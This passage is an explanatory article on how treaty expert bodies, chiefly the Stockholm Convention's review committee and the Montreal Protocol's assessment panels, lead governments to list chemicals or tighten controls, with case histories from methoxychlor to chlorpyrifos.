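# Scientific and technical advisory bodies that trigger treaty updates

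## What does it mean for experts to trigger a treaty update?

Some treaties have a standing body of experts whose findings lead governments to change what the treaty requires. In October 2019 one such body concluded that methoxychlor, an insecticide that had replaced DDT in many uses, met its treaty's criteria for a chemical that persists, builds up in living things, travels long distances and does harm. In May 2023 governments added methoxychlor to the treaty's list of chemicals to eliminate, and the ban took effect in February 2025.

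That treaty is the 2001 Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants. The Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee's *Risk profile for methoxychlor* (2021) sets out the experts' reasoning. The experts moved a proposal along a fixed route, and governments made the final decision. A trigger, in this sense, is a rule or practice by which an expert finding starts, shapes or completes a change in treaty obligations. Triggers range from advice that governments can ignore to findings that change the rules without a new decision, and the methoxychlor case is much closer to advice.

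Most of the experience comes from the expert bodies of four treaties:

- The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that deplete the ozone layer, has three panels, on atmospheric science, on environmental effects, and on technology and economics, according to UNEP's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer*, a guide from the UN Environment Programme for new delegates.
- The Stockholm Convention has the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee, whose 31 experts review the chemicals that governments nominate.
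- Under the International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization (WHO) convenes emergency committees, which advise its Director-General on whether an outbreak or similar event is an international emergency.
- The International Whaling Commission has a Scientific Committee, which advises member governments on whale populations and on the catches those populations can bear.

Unlike the other bodies, the WHO committees prompt emergency measures under a treaty rather than changes to its text. A committee advises the Director-General, who may then declare an emergency under the International Health Regulations.

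### Some terms

A party is a state, or a body such as the EU, that a treaty binds. The European Union (2019) cited its own standing "as a Party to the Convention" when it prepared to propose methoxychlor. The conference of the parties is the gathering of all parties that takes a treaty's formal decisions. For the Stockholm Convention it met in Geneva in May 2023 and listed methoxychlor. (The Montreal Protocol's equivalent is the Meeting of the Parties.)

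Conferences try to decide by consensus, which means that no party formally objects. Many treaties let them vote only if that fails. Expert bodies often work the same way. For example, the Stockholm committee could not reach consensus on the pesticide endosulfan and advanced it by majority vote at all three stages of review, according to *Summary report, 24–28 January 2022* (2022) by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a service that covers environmental negotiations.

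An annex, or schedule, is the part of a treaty that contains its lists, limits and numbers. Annex A of the Stockholm Convention names the chemicals that parties must eliminate. An amendment is a change to a treaty's text or annexes, but the term covers changes that become binding in different ways. The methoxychlor listing was an amendment to Annex A, yet most parties never had to ratify it, that is, to give formal consent through their own national procedures. Adding a new substance to the Montreal Protocol's annexes is also an amendment, but it binds only the parties that ratify it.

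Under the Montreal Protocol, an adjustment is a change to the controls on substances the protocol already covers, and it binds all parties without ratification. The parties cut production and consumption this way in London in June 1990. An opt-out is a party's notice that it does not accept a change that would otherwise bind it. The United Kingdom sent one on 19 February 2025, a week before the methoxychlor listing took effect, saying it was "currently unable to accept" the listing (United Nations, *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland*, 2025).

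### Why lists and numbers sit in annexes

The main text of the Stockholm Convention is hard to change. Under the amendment rules in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2001), any party can propose an amendment with six months' notice, and the conference adopts it by consensus or, if that fails, by a three-fourths vote. The amendment takes effect only once three-fourths of the parties have ratified it, and only for those that have. With the 186 parties the convention had in May 2023, that means 140 ratifications.

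A change to the lists of chemicals in Annexes A, B and C requires the same notice and vote as an amendment to the treaty's text, but takes effect differently. The UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's official records as its depositary, notifies the parties of the change. One year later, the change binds every party that has not opted out. A government that does nothing is therefore bound by an annex change but not by a text amendment.

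An exception applies to parties that declared, on joining, that no change to these lists would bind them until they accepted it. The Republic of Korea, which made that declaration, accepted one change to Annex A on 6 November 2024, and the change became binding there 90 days later, according to the United Nations' *Republic of Korea* (2024).

This difference in defaults is probably the main reason negotiators put lists and numbers in annexes when they expect the technical facts to change, and it would apply equally to a compute threshold for AI models. The convention's list of persistent pollutants grew from 12 chemicals or groups of chemicals in 2001 to 34 by May 2023, according to the joint secretariat of the Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm Conventions (2023). If each addition had needed 140 ratifications, some of those chemicals would very likely still not be covered.

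An annex isn't the only way to get this effect, though. The Montreal Protocol's reduction schedules sit in its main text, in Articles 2A to 2J, and the parties can still tighten them without ratification, because UNEP's *Article 2* provides for adjustments. What counts is the procedure that goes with a number, more than where in the treaty the number stands. The procedures compare as follows:

| What changes | Vote if consensus fails | Whom the change binds, and when |
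|---|---|---|
| Stockholm Convention, main text | Three-fourths | Parties that ratify, once three-fourths of all parties have |
| Stockholm Convention, Annexes A, B and C (the chemicals) | Three-fourths | Parties that have not opted out, after one year |
| Stockholm Convention, Annexes D, E and F (the committee's criteria) | No vote; consensus only | All parties, on a date set in the decision |
| Montreal Protocol, adjustment | Two-thirds, with a majority among developing countries and a majority among the rest | All parties, normally after six months |

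The parties to the Stockholm Convention made their list of chemicals easier to change than the criteria for listing a chemical, since a single objection can block a change to the criteria. The parties to the Montreal Protocol gave up the right to opt out of stricter limits only for substances they had already agreed to control. A party can be bound by a stricter limit on one of those substances even if it voted against it, but it can't be bound by a limit on a new substance without its agreement.

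The London meeting of June 1990 shows roughly how much time ratification adds. The adjustments adopted on 29 June entered into force on 7 March 1991, a little over eight months later, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). An amendment adopted at the meeting on the same day entered into force on 10 August 1992, more than two years later, and only for the parties that had ratified it.

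One reason governments want an expert finding before they use these quicker routes is the principle, stated in the Montreal Protocol's preamble (reproduced in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Montreal Protocol*), that measures should rest on "relevant scientific knowledge" and take technical and economic considerations into account. The adjustment rule applies this principle: the parties are to base adjustments on the panels' assessments. Another reason is probably more political. A government that accepts quick changes accepts that other governments may outvote it. If a proposal must first pass a review against criteria that everyone agreed beforehand, that government has some assurance that the majority is not simply targeting its industry.

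### From a question to a binding rule

Every case of this kind runs through the same five steps, although the people and the deadlines differ. For methoxychlor they went like this:

1. Someone asks the question. Any party to the Stockholm Convention can nominate a chemical, and the EU nominated methoxychlor in May 2019.
2. Experts assess the evidence. The review committee checked the nomination against the screening criteria in October 2019. It then wrote a risk profile from published studies and from information that parties and observers sent in.
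3. The experts state a finding. In January 2021 the committee concluded that methoxychlor was likely to cause significant harm far from where people had used it, so that "global action is warranted". A year later it recommended a listing in Annex A with no specific exemptions (time-limited permissions to keep making or using a chemical for a named purpose), as the Stockholm Convention (2022) website reports.
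4. Governments decide. The conference of the parties listed methoxychlor in May 2023.
5. The decision binds. The listing entered into force on 26 February 2025 for all parties except the United Kingdom and those that must first accept each change, according to the United Nations' *Entry into Force of Amendments to Annex A* (2025).

The process took almost six years, and the experts' work took less than half of that. They had finished by the end of January 2022, about 32 months after the nomination. The ban took another 37 months to become binding because the recommendation had to wait more than a year for the next conference, the depositary did not send the formal notice until February 2024, and parties then had a year to opt out.

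Methoxychlor was also an easy case. No party told the committee that it still used the chemical, none asked for an exemption, and many countries had stopped making and using it almost 20 years earlier. The same conference listed UV-328, a plastics additive, and six parties, including the EU and Norway, opted out of that listing. The United Nations' *European Union* (2025) dates the EU's notice to 24 February 2025, two days before the listing took effect.

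Under the Montreal Protocol, expert reviews follow a schedule and don't need a nomination. Article 6, quoted in UNEP's primer, requires the parties to assess at least every four years whether their controls are adequate. At least a year before each assessment, they must convene panels of experts, which report within a year. The parties can also put specific questions to the panels between assessments. A party that wants tighter controls must still submit a proposal six months before the meeting that is to adopt it. The parties "may decide" to act on the assessments, but they can also leave the controls unchanged.

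### Assessing, recommending and deciding

Discussions of "science-based" treaties often conflate three jobs. Assessing evidence means answering questions such as whether methoxychlor persists in sediment. Recommending a measure means proposing a response, such as a ban with no exemptions. Deciding means adopting the measure, which makes it legally binding on the parties.

Expert bodies divide these jobs differently. The Montreal Protocol's technology and economics panel mostly keeps to assessment. UNEP notes that under the panel's terms of reference, it "does not evaluate policy issues and does not recommend policy", although it can offer technical recommendations when the parties ask for them. The Stockholm committee both assesses and recommends, but neither body makes the final decision. The Stockholm conference has to take "due account" of the committee's recommendation, but the recommendation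 is not legally binding. InforMEA's *Listing methoxychlor* reproduces a decision in which the parties only took note of the recommendation before deciding for themselves. In practice they have usually agreed with the committee. By January 2022 the conference had listed all 18 of the pollutants the committee had recommended, by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's count.

The committee has more power when it rejects a nomination. If it finds that a nomination fails the screening criteria, it sets the proposal aside before the conference can consider a listing. A party can then resubmit the proposal and, if the committee refuses it again, challenge the refusal before the conference, which may order the review to continue. Governments therefore have the final say here too, but only if one of them pursues the proposal.

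Assessing and recommending are not as separate as the experts' job descriptions suggest. In October 2025 the committee agreed that a group of brominated dioxins and furans, toxic by-products of burning waste and similar processes, met all the criteria for a persistent organic pollutant. It could not agree on whether global control measures were warranted, according to the Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm Conventions' *Experts defer decision on new dioxins* (2025). Members wanted more evidence, particularly on the link between long-range transport and effects on human health, and the committee put a revised draft on its agenda for September 2026 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *22nd Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee*). Whether measures are "warranted" is a question about action, so toxicologists who agree on every measurement can still answer it differently.

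Something similar happened in January 2022 over Dechlorane Plus, a flame retardant. The committee was still at the risk profile stage, which considers whether a chemical does enough harm to justify global action. The costs of controlling it are considered only at the next stage, but the member from India asked for more information on the socio-economic implications, especially for developing countries, before any decision. The members from Japan and Denmark wanted to wait for the results of a British study on fish. The member from Norway objected that colleagues were demanding more data on harmful effects than they had for the other criteria. The dispute was partly about toxicology and partly about how much evidence is enough to act on, which toxicology can't settle. Under the convention, a lack of full scientific certainty is not supposed to hold a proposal back. The chair pointed out that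 a delay would push the chemical from the 2023 conference to the one in 2025, and the committee, citing the precautionary approach, let the proposal go forward.

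## How do the Montreal Protocol's panels lead to tighter controls?

The Montreal Protocol's panels report to governments on a fixed cycle. Only the governments can change the controls, and the treaty gives them a quick way to act on the reports. Between 1990 and 2007, governments used it six times to cut ozone-depleting substances faster than they had first agreed. The findings alone were not enough, because industry needed substitutes and developing countries wanted help paying for them.

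### Three panels on a four-year cycle

The parties set up the panels in 1989. Article 6 requires an assessment every four years, and the panels have completed nine since 1991, according to *Ensuring the viability of Montreal Protocol operations* (2026), an options paper by the Ozone Secretariat, the UNEP office that services the treaty.

The Scientific Assessment Panel reports on the state of the ozone layer and related atmospheric questions, such as the links between ozone and climate. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel, made up mainly of photobiologists and photochemists, studies how a thinner ozone layer affects people and ecosystems. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel assesses whether the world can manage without a given substance by studying substitutes, production, emissions and requests for exemptions. Roughly speaking, the first two panels give governments possible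 reasons to act, and the technology panel advises them on how quickly they could do so.

Each cycle starts when the governments adopt terms of reference that set the questions for each panel and the deadline. The panels write their assessments, and in the following year their co-chairs combine the findings in a synthesis report. The governments consider the results and then write the questions for the next round.

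Between assessments, a government that wants the panels to study something new has to persuade other governments to request it. In July 2026 Lesotho proposed requesting information on nitrous oxide, which it called the last ozone-depleting substance that the Protocol does not control. It withdrew the proposal the same week but said it might try again, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

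The panels are cheap by the standards of international bodies because their experts are volunteers. In 2025, venues and travel for the panels' own meetings cost about $339,000, or 6% of the trust fund that pays for the treaty's operations. Nearly all of that money paid for experts from developing countries to attend. Sending panel members to the parties' meetings cost another $63,000. The panels also save money by using free meeting rooms, sometimes provided by companies with an interest in the subject. Danfoss, a Danish maker of cooling components, and Midea, a Chinese maker of air conditioners, each hosted the refrigeration committee that year.

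### The technology panel and its five committees

Five technical options committees do most of the technology panel's detailed work. They cover foams; fire suppression; medical and chemical uses, such as inhalers; methyl bromide; and refrigeration, air conditioning and heat pumps. In 2026 the panel had 19 members and each committee had between 14 and 38. The panel and its committees meet every year to write a progress report, and they take on extra tasks from the parties, such as judging a new way to destroy old refrigerants.

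Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, members serve as individuals and take no instructions from governments or companies. Current representatives of a party cannot sit on the panel. The committees work by consensus but must record minority views. The panel must pass on their reports unaltered, except for corrections that the committee's co-chairs have agreed to.

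Because of the rule against recommending policy, the panels word their suggestions as options for the parties to consider. In July 2026 the medical and chemicals committee reported that steam plasma arc, a Canadian technology for destroying refrigerants, was distinct from those already on the approved list. It told the parties that they "may wish to consider" approving it. The parties approved it four months later, in November, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The question was narrow and technical, and the decision caused little argument.

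Other findings point just as clearly to a policy, without the panel proposing one. The fire suppression committee expects supplies of halon 1301, a fire-extinguishing gas that developed countries stopped making in 1994, to run out in 2035, give or take four years. Aircraft designs now in production will depend on it for at least another 50 years. The committee suggested that parties might reconsider how they handle requests for essential uses. That could lead to new production, although the committee did not ask for it.

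The panel sometimes goes further. At the same meeting, it argued that countries should align their rules on PFAS, a large family of persistent fluorinated chemicals that includes some substitutes for halons. The EU, which was preparing its own PFAS restrictions, questioned the panel, which replied that it was always "policy neutral". But a call to align rules is hard to describe as neutral, even if the technical reasons for it are good.

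### Adjusting a control and adding a substance

Article 2 of the Protocol lets the parties adjust the ozone-depleting potential of each substance and the amount and timing of cuts in production and consumption. A substance's ozone-depleting potential is how much ozone a tonne of it destroys compared with a tonne of a reference CFC.

The voting rule for cases where consensus fails has changed since 1987. In UNEP's text of the original article, the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances. This gave the United States, the European Community and other large users considerable weight. The London Amendment replaced the consumption condition with the present requirement of separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest.

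The parties have never used either version. During a dispute over the membership of a compliance committee in July 2026, the treaty's Executive Secretary, Megumi Seki, hoped for consensus because any vote would have been the first under the Protocol. The parties settled the dispute by acclamation. The possibility of a vote may still discourage a single government from blocking a change, but the record can't show how much.

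An adjustment normally becomes binding six months after the depositary sends out notice of it. The parties adopted one set of adjustments in Vienna on 7 December 1995, and the changes to three of the annexes took effect for all parties on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). Those changes became binding eight months after the parties adopted them, about the same delay as for the London adjustments.

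Adding a substance also starts from the panels' assessments, but it follows the slower amendment procedure of the 1985 Vienna Convention, the Protocol's parent treaty. The Kigali Amendment of October 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. It entered into force in January 2019. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). It still did not bind the other 22.

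This gives negotiators a reason to get a substance onto the list early, even with weak controls, because they can tighten the controls later without another round of ratification. That is how it went both with CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons, once common in refrigerators, aerosols and foams) and with their transitional substitutes, the hydrochlorofluorocarbons or HCFCs, which destroy much less ozone per tonne. The percentages below are cuts from each substance's baseline:

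| Controls | Before the adjustment | After the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs, developed countries (1990) | 20% from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 | 50% from 1995, 85% from 1997, 100% from 2000 |
| Halons, developed countries (1990) | Freeze from 1992 | Freeze from 1992, 50% from 1995, 100% from 2000 except for essential uses |
| HCFCs, developed countries (2007) | Consumption: 65% from 2010, 90% from 2015, 99.5% from 2020, 100% from 2030. Production: freeze only | Consumption and production: 75% from 2010, 90% from 2015, 99.5% from 2020, 100% from 2030 |
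| HCFCs, developing countries (2007) | Freeze from 2016, 100% from 2040 | Freeze from 2013, 10% from 2015, 35% from 2020, 67.5% from 2025, 97.5% on average from 2030, 100% from 2040 |

### London, 1990

The negotiators of 1987 expected to revise the limits they set. They made the 50% cut in CFCs the default, to apply unless the parties voted to drop it in light of the panels' assessments. Dropping it required the votes of two-thirds of the parties, representing two-thirds of consumption.

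The first panels reported in 1989. The scientists attributed the Antarctic ozone hole mainly to chlorine and bromine from man-made chemicals. They also calculated that even if every country followed the 1987 controls, chlorine in the atmosphere would at least double over the following century. One way to restore the Antarctic ozone layer to something like its natural state was to eliminate emissions of CFCs, halons, and two solvents that the Protocol did not yet cover, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. The technology reviewers judged that industry could cut the five controlled CFCs by at least 95% by 2000.

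Together, those two findings made a complete phase-out look necessary and possible. UNEP's Executive Director then used them to propose specific cuts to a working group of governments. A paper on the Ozone Secretariat's website lists the proposed cuts for carbon tetrachloride as 85% by 1995 and 100% by 2000, which the parties later adopted unchanged. Lawyers split the package into an amendment for countries to ratify and adjustments that the meeting could adopt by decision, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report Of The First Session Of The Third Meeting*.

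The meeting adopted both the adjustments and the amendment in London in June 1990. The adjustments, reproduced in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex I* (1990), begin by stating that the parties acted "on the basis of assessments made pursuant to Article 6". The amendment added ten more CFCs and the two solvents. According to *Montreal Protocol amendment increases CFC/halon controls*, a notice from the EU information service CORDIS, the European Community's Council also cited the latest scientific evidence when it approved the package, and only the amendment needed its approval.

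The date for phasing out CFCs was a compromise between governments about cost, and the panels did not settle it. In London, thirteen countries, including West Germany, Canada and Australia, declared that they would phase out CFCs by 1997 at the latest. They had read the same assessments as the governments that held out for 2000, and there was no chemical basis for choosing one year over the other.

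Industry had also moved by the time the panels reported. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had announced more than a year earlier, in March 1988, that it would stop making them. The company already had substitutes in development, and a phase-out that applied to everyone would create a market for them. Many of the technology reviewers worked for companies that used or made the chemicals, so they were probably both reporting industry's plans and shaping them, though it's hard to say how much of each.

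Money mattered most to the countries that had not yet joined the Protocol, including China and India, whose future refrigerators could have offset much of what other countries cut. The panels could show that a phase-out would fail without those two countries, but only donors could persuade them to join. The London meeting set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra costs that developing countries face in meeting the controls. Donors agreed to $160 million for its first three years, with another $80 million if China and India joined. Both did within two years or so.

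In 1992, after further evidence of ozone loss, the parties moved the end of CFC production in developed countries forward again, to 1996.

### HCFCs, 2007

Governments brought HCFCs under the Protocol by amendment in 1992, with a long phase-out because industry needed them to replace CFCs. By the mid-2000s, production in developing countries was growing much faster than expected. Those countries faced no limit until 2016, when their use would be capped at its 2015 level, so they had an incentive to use more before the cap was set.

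In late 2006 the parties asked the technology panel to assess further measures against ozone depletion, with a focus on HCFCs. By March 2007 nine parties had submitted six proposals for a faster phase-out, meeting the deadline six months before the September meeting. The sponsors included the United States, Argentina, Brazil, Norway, Switzerland and several small or poor countries. The panel's report arrived in the summer, when governments were already bargaining over the proposals. In this case the experts did more to help governments choose between options than to start the process.

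The 2006 scientific assessment included an earlier HCFC phase-out among the options that would speed the ozone layer's recovery. The technology panel's report compared the emissions that different phase-out schedules would avoid, measured by their effects on both ozone and climate. The climate benefit was large because HCFCs are also strong greenhouse gases, and it drew in governments that might not have spent much effort on preventing the last few percent of ozone damage.

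The parties adopted the new schedule in Montreal in September 2007, and it took effect on 14 May 2008. Developing countries accepted a freeze three years earlier than under the previous schedule and an end to nearly all use ten years earlier. In return, donors agreed that the Multilateral Fund would have enough money to cover the agreed extra costs. The schedule also allows developing countries to use an average of 2.5% of their baseline a year between 2030 and 2040 to service old equipment. The parties had promised to review this allowance, and in July 2025 a working group agreed to leave it unchanged, without a formal decision.

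For many kinds of refrigeration and air conditioning, the obvious replacement for an HCFC was an HFC, which doesn't deplete the ozone layer but does warm the climate. The 2007 decision urged parties to choose alternatives that did less harm to the climate, but it couldn't control HFCs because they weren't on the protocol's list of controlled substances. Parties added them nine years later through the Kigali Amendment.

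### Methyl bromide

Exemptions for methyl bromide put much more strain on the experts. Farmers use this gas to sterilise soil before planting strawberries and tomatoes, and exporters use it to fumigate cargo. Developed countries were to phase it out by 2005, but the treaty text in the Ozone Secretariat's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* exempts the amounts needed for "uses agreed by [the parties] to be critical uses". The strain is greater because a finding about a critical use can cause one country's growers to lose their next crop, while an assessment of the ozone layer affects every country somewhat.

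The parties set the criteria for critical uses of methyl bromide in 1997. A use is critical only if losing methyl bromide would significantly disrupt a market and no technically and economically feasible alternative exists. The country must also be trying to reduce its use, and it can have new production only if existing stocks can't meet the need. A government sends its nomination to the secretariat early in the year. The methyl bromide committee examines each crop and region, often asks for more data, and recommends the full amount, a smaller amount or nothing. The government can respond before the committee finalises its advice. The Meeting of the Parties then decides the tonnage.

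In the first round, the United States nominated about 9,900 tonnes for 2005, or 39% of its 1991 consumption. The EU and others wanted to limit any country's new production to 30%, a figure that is not in the criteria. The annual meeting in November 2003 ended without agreement, so the parties had to call the first extraordinary meeting in the Protocol's history. There, in March 2004, they granted the eleven applicants a total of about 13,400 tonnes. The United States received 8,942 tonnes for critical uses but could produce or import only 7,659 tonnes of that, exactly 30% of its 1991 consumption, and had to take the rest from stocks. The final agreement thus combined a use-by-use review with a political limit on new production.

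The exemption system had critics on both sides. The sociologist Brian Gareau argued that the word "economically" in the criteria had turned an ozone treaty into a means of protecting Californian strawberry growers from competition. A grower with a workable alternative could still qualify because the alternative cost more. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, sued over the US rule implementing the exemptions, arguing that it allowed more new methyl bromide than the parties' decisions permitted, given the country's large stocks. In 2006 a federal appeals court rejected the case because the parties' decisions were not law that American courts could enforce. Applicant governments, by contrast, complained that the committee cut their requests without explaining its reasons well enough. In 2004 the parties rewrote the committee's working procedures, partly in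 response.

The best argument for the committee is that exemptions for the United States fell from about 9,550 tonnes in 2005 (including a later top-up) to 235 tonnes in 2016, and it requested none for the years after that. Every exemption expired, so growers had to show again each year that nothing else worked, and fewer of them could. Yearly renewal can therefore lead to a phase-out even if the reviewer is too generous in any one year.

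Methyl bromide used for quarantine and for treating goods before shipment has never counted towards the treaty's limits, so no country has to justify these uses each year. In July 2026 the committee reported that the level of methyl bromide in the atmosphere had stopped falling because these uses "continue unabated", although effective alternatives exist. China and New Zealand had cut their consumption sharply over the previous decade, while India and Pakistan had increased theirs. Quarantine and farming aren't perfectly comparable, because most farming can more easily do without the gas. But the same experts have reported to the same governments on both kinds of use for years, and the large reductions came where the exemption expired unless someone renewed it.

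### Fewer meetings, fewer reports?

The tenth assessment is due at the end of December 2026, and the parties will consider it in 2027. The assessment process may be somewhat leaner by then. The secretariat has warned that without savings, the treaty's trust fund would fall below its required reserve by 2031.

In July 2026 the parties received three scenarios for their meetings. They could keep the current arrangements. They could keep the annual Meeting of the Parties but move the mid-year working group online, which would save about $45,000 in travel for the panels. Or they could hold the Meeting of the Parties every two years from 2028, and the panels might then give progress reports every four years instead of annually. The full assessment would stay on its four-year cycle in all three scenarios, with the next one due in 2030.

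Meeting every two years would slow adjustments too, since only a Meeting of the Parties can adopt them. A proposal that just missed the six-month deadline could wait more than two years for a decision, unless the parties called an extraordinary meeting. Cutting the panels' meetings would also save little, since they account for only 4–6% of the fund's spending in a typical year.

The Meeting of the Parties in Kigali, from 2 to 7 November 2026, agreed on modest savings. It shortened the 2027 working group meeting from five days to four as a trial and moved the presentation of the technology panel's progress report online. The methyl bromide and foams committees will now report every two years unless the parties need something sooner, and some technical groups will meet in person less often. The Ozone Secretariat's summary of the outcomes does not list two larger savings, holding meetings of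 the parties every two years and leaving four years between the panels' progress reports.

The Kigali meeting also had to set the Multilateral Fund's budget for 2027–2029, using an estimate it had requested from the technology panel. The panel put the need at between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, as allAfrica reported during the talks. The parties agreed on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years. Donors had been saying since July that the panel's figures were too high. The United States called its scenarios "maximalist", and New Zealand pointed out that overestimates had already left the fund with a large unspent balance. China, Indonesia and others wanted the fund to match the panel's estimate. The donors may have had a point about the unspent money, but the final figure was little more than half of the panel's lowest estimate.

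The scientific and technology panels again reported that the atmosphere contains more HFC-23 than countries' reported emissions can explain. HFC-23 is a very potent greenhouse gas and a by-product of making HCFC-22. Someone is presumably under-reporting emissions or failing to destroy the gas. The parties accepted the finding but didn't agree on a remedy. They encouraged one another to share measurements voluntarily and asked the scientific panel for more analysis.

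## How does a chemical get onto the Stockholm Convention's lists?

Unlike the Montreal Protocol's panels, which mostly offer governments options, the Stockholm Convention's review committee recommends a particular ban or restriction. Governments have so far listed every chemical it has recommended. They had listed all 22 by September 2024, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *20th Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2024), and they added three more in 2025. But they do change the exemptions that come with a ban. For the insecticide chlorpyrifos, the committee recommended seven exemptions and governments adopted 22.

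### The three reviews

Article 8 of the convention sets out the procedure. A party nominates a chemical, and the secretariat checks that the nomination is complete and passes it to the committee. Governments designate the committee's 31 experts. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, Africa has eight seats, Asia and the Pacific eight, Western Europe and allied countries seven, Latin America and the Caribbean five, and Central and Eastern Europe three (though in 2025 that last group could not agree on whom to nominate). The members try to reach consensus, but as a last resort they can adopt a recommendation by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting.

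The first review is a screening against Annex D, which sets out four properties of a persistent organic pollutant. Three of them have numbers attached:

| Property | Numerical test | Other evidence that can satisfy the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Half-life above two months in water, or above six months in soil or sediment | Signs that the chemical is otherwise persistent enough to justify a review |
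| Bioaccumulation | More than 5,000 times as concentrated in aquatic life as in the water around it or, without such data, a log Kow above 5 | High build-up in other species, high toxicity, or monitoring data from wildlife |
| Long-range transport | Half-life in air above two days, if the case rests on the chemical's properties and it travels mainly by air | Worrying levels measured far from any source, or monitoring data showing that it may have travelled |
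| Adverse effects | None | Evidence of harm to people or the environment, or toxicity data that point to possible harm |

(Log Kow measures how much better a chemical dissolves in octanol, a stand-in for body fat, than in water. A value of 5 means 100,000 times better.)

A chemical can miss one of the numerical thresholds and still pass. If its half-life in soil is only four months, for example, the committee may decide that other evidence of persistence is good enough. Under Article 8, members must apply the criteria flexibly and weigh all the information together, so even the stage that looks most mechanical involves judgement. UV-328, a plastics additive, passed in January 2021 although members still had doubts about how it travelled. One proposed route was through plastic debris in the ocean and seabirds. The committee then decided to write guidance on what counts as long-range transport.

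The second review produces a risk profile under Annex E. The committee asks parties and observers for data on production, uses, releases and hazards, and decides whether the chemical's spread is likely to cause enough harm to warrant global action. The third review produces a risk management evaluation under Annex F, which covers costs, alternatives and the effects of a ban on farming, health and industry. The committee then recommends listing the chemical in one or more of three annexes. Annex A is for chemicals that parties must eliminate. Annex B is for chemicals that parties must restrict, such as DDT, which some countries still spray to control mosquitoes that carry malaria. Annex C is for unintended by-products.

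The conference of the parties then decides, by a three-fourths vote if necessary, and a party can opt out of the decision. A party that wants to avoid only part of a ban can register for a specific exemption, which normally expires five years after the listing takes effect.

The conference can extend that period. In 2025 the Republic of Korea asked for more time to use firefighting foams containing PFOA and PFOS, two long-lived fluorinated chemicals. Many parties had reservations, but the conference extended the exemption by four years, to June 2030. The system is looser than the Montreal Protocol's, which grants yearly exemptions for methyl bromide.

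### Ten years for one chemical, three votes for another

The committee meets about once a year and usually takes a chemical through one stage per meeting, so even a smooth review lasts about two years. Article 8 sets no time limit on reviews. In 2006 the committee agreed to draft a risk profile for short-chain chlorinated paraffins, industrial chemicals used in plastics, paints and metalworking fluids. It returned to them several times before recommending a listing in 2016. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2025 Conferences of the Parties to the Basel, Rotterdam, and Stockholm Conventions* (2025) attributes the delay partly to the number of products that contained the chemicals. The parties listed them in 2017, with several exemptions.

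By then, many manufacturers could readily switch to medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, a closely related group of chemicals. These passed screening in January 2022, and the parties listed them in May 2025. The second review was much faster than the first, but the need for it suggests that while the committee examines one chemical, industry can move to a similar one that no treaty covers.

Endosulfan, an insecticide, was listed faster because the committee was willing to vote. India, the largest producer, opposed a ban, and members could not agree on whether the chemical met the screening criteria. The committee settled the question by majority vote in 2008, and did the same at the risk profile and risk management stages over the next two years. The parties listed endosulfan in 2011, with exemptions for named combinations of crops and pests that made the ban acceptable to India.

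The committee seems more reluctant to vote now. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *21st Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2025) describes the closing debate in October 2025 on brominated dioxins and furans. Many members wanted to move the chemicals to the next stage, but the members from India, China and the Maldives objected that the evidence was unconvincing. The Indian member cited studies that were not in the draft risk profile, and the chair ruled that the committee could not discuss papers its members hadn't reviewed. The Zambian member asked the objectors for evidence that the chemicals failed the criteria.

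The committee deferred the decision. Thirty members attended the meeting, so three opponents alone could not have defeated a two-thirds vote, although other members may have shared their doubts without saying so. IPEN, a network of campaign groups against toxic pollution, complained that "a few individuals blocked progress" and that global controls would have to wait until after the 2027 conference. The delay isn't clearly a mistake, even under the convention's precautionary approach, because the data had real gaps. The group could contain up to 4,200 compounds, and for many of them the draft inferred toxicity from better-studied chlorinated relatives.

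The Stockholm Convention's *Twenty-second meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee (POPRC.22)* lists two first-time nominations on the committee's agenda for 21–25 September 2026 in Rome, in addition to the revised draft on these dioxins. Norway nominated decabromodiphenylethane (DBDPE) and the EU nominated TBPH, both flame retardants common in plastics. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the committee only had to decide whether to draft a fuller risk profile for these two chemicals. Two more stages would have to follow, so the parties were very unlikely to list either one before their 2029 conference.

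### Chlorpyrifos: from seven exemptions to 22

Chlorpyrifos was a harder case than methoxychlor because many farmers still depended on it. It kills a wide range of insects, and people also use it against termites, locusts and cattle ticks. It damages the nervous system, and there is strong evidence that exposure before birth harms children's brain development. It has also contaminated the Arctic, including the traditional foods of Indigenous peoples there.

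The EU, which had already banned chlorpyrifos, nominated it in 2021. It passed the committee's screening in January 2022. In September 2022 some members questioned how severe its effects were, and the committee put off adopting the risk profile. The committee adopted the profile in October 2023, leaving for September 2024 the question of which uses a ban should still allow.

By then 42 countries had banned chlorpyrifos completely. The German member, who had drafted the risk management evaluation, reported that alternatives existed for every use. Members from Argentina, Canada, Finland, Japan, Jordan and Switzerland, among others, wanted a ban with no exemptions. The Chinese member replied that the draft did not account for the cost of alternatives in developing countries, and an observer from China said they cost three to four times as much as chlorpyrifos. The Kenyan member wanted time to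 test alternatives that nobody had studied in tropical conditions.

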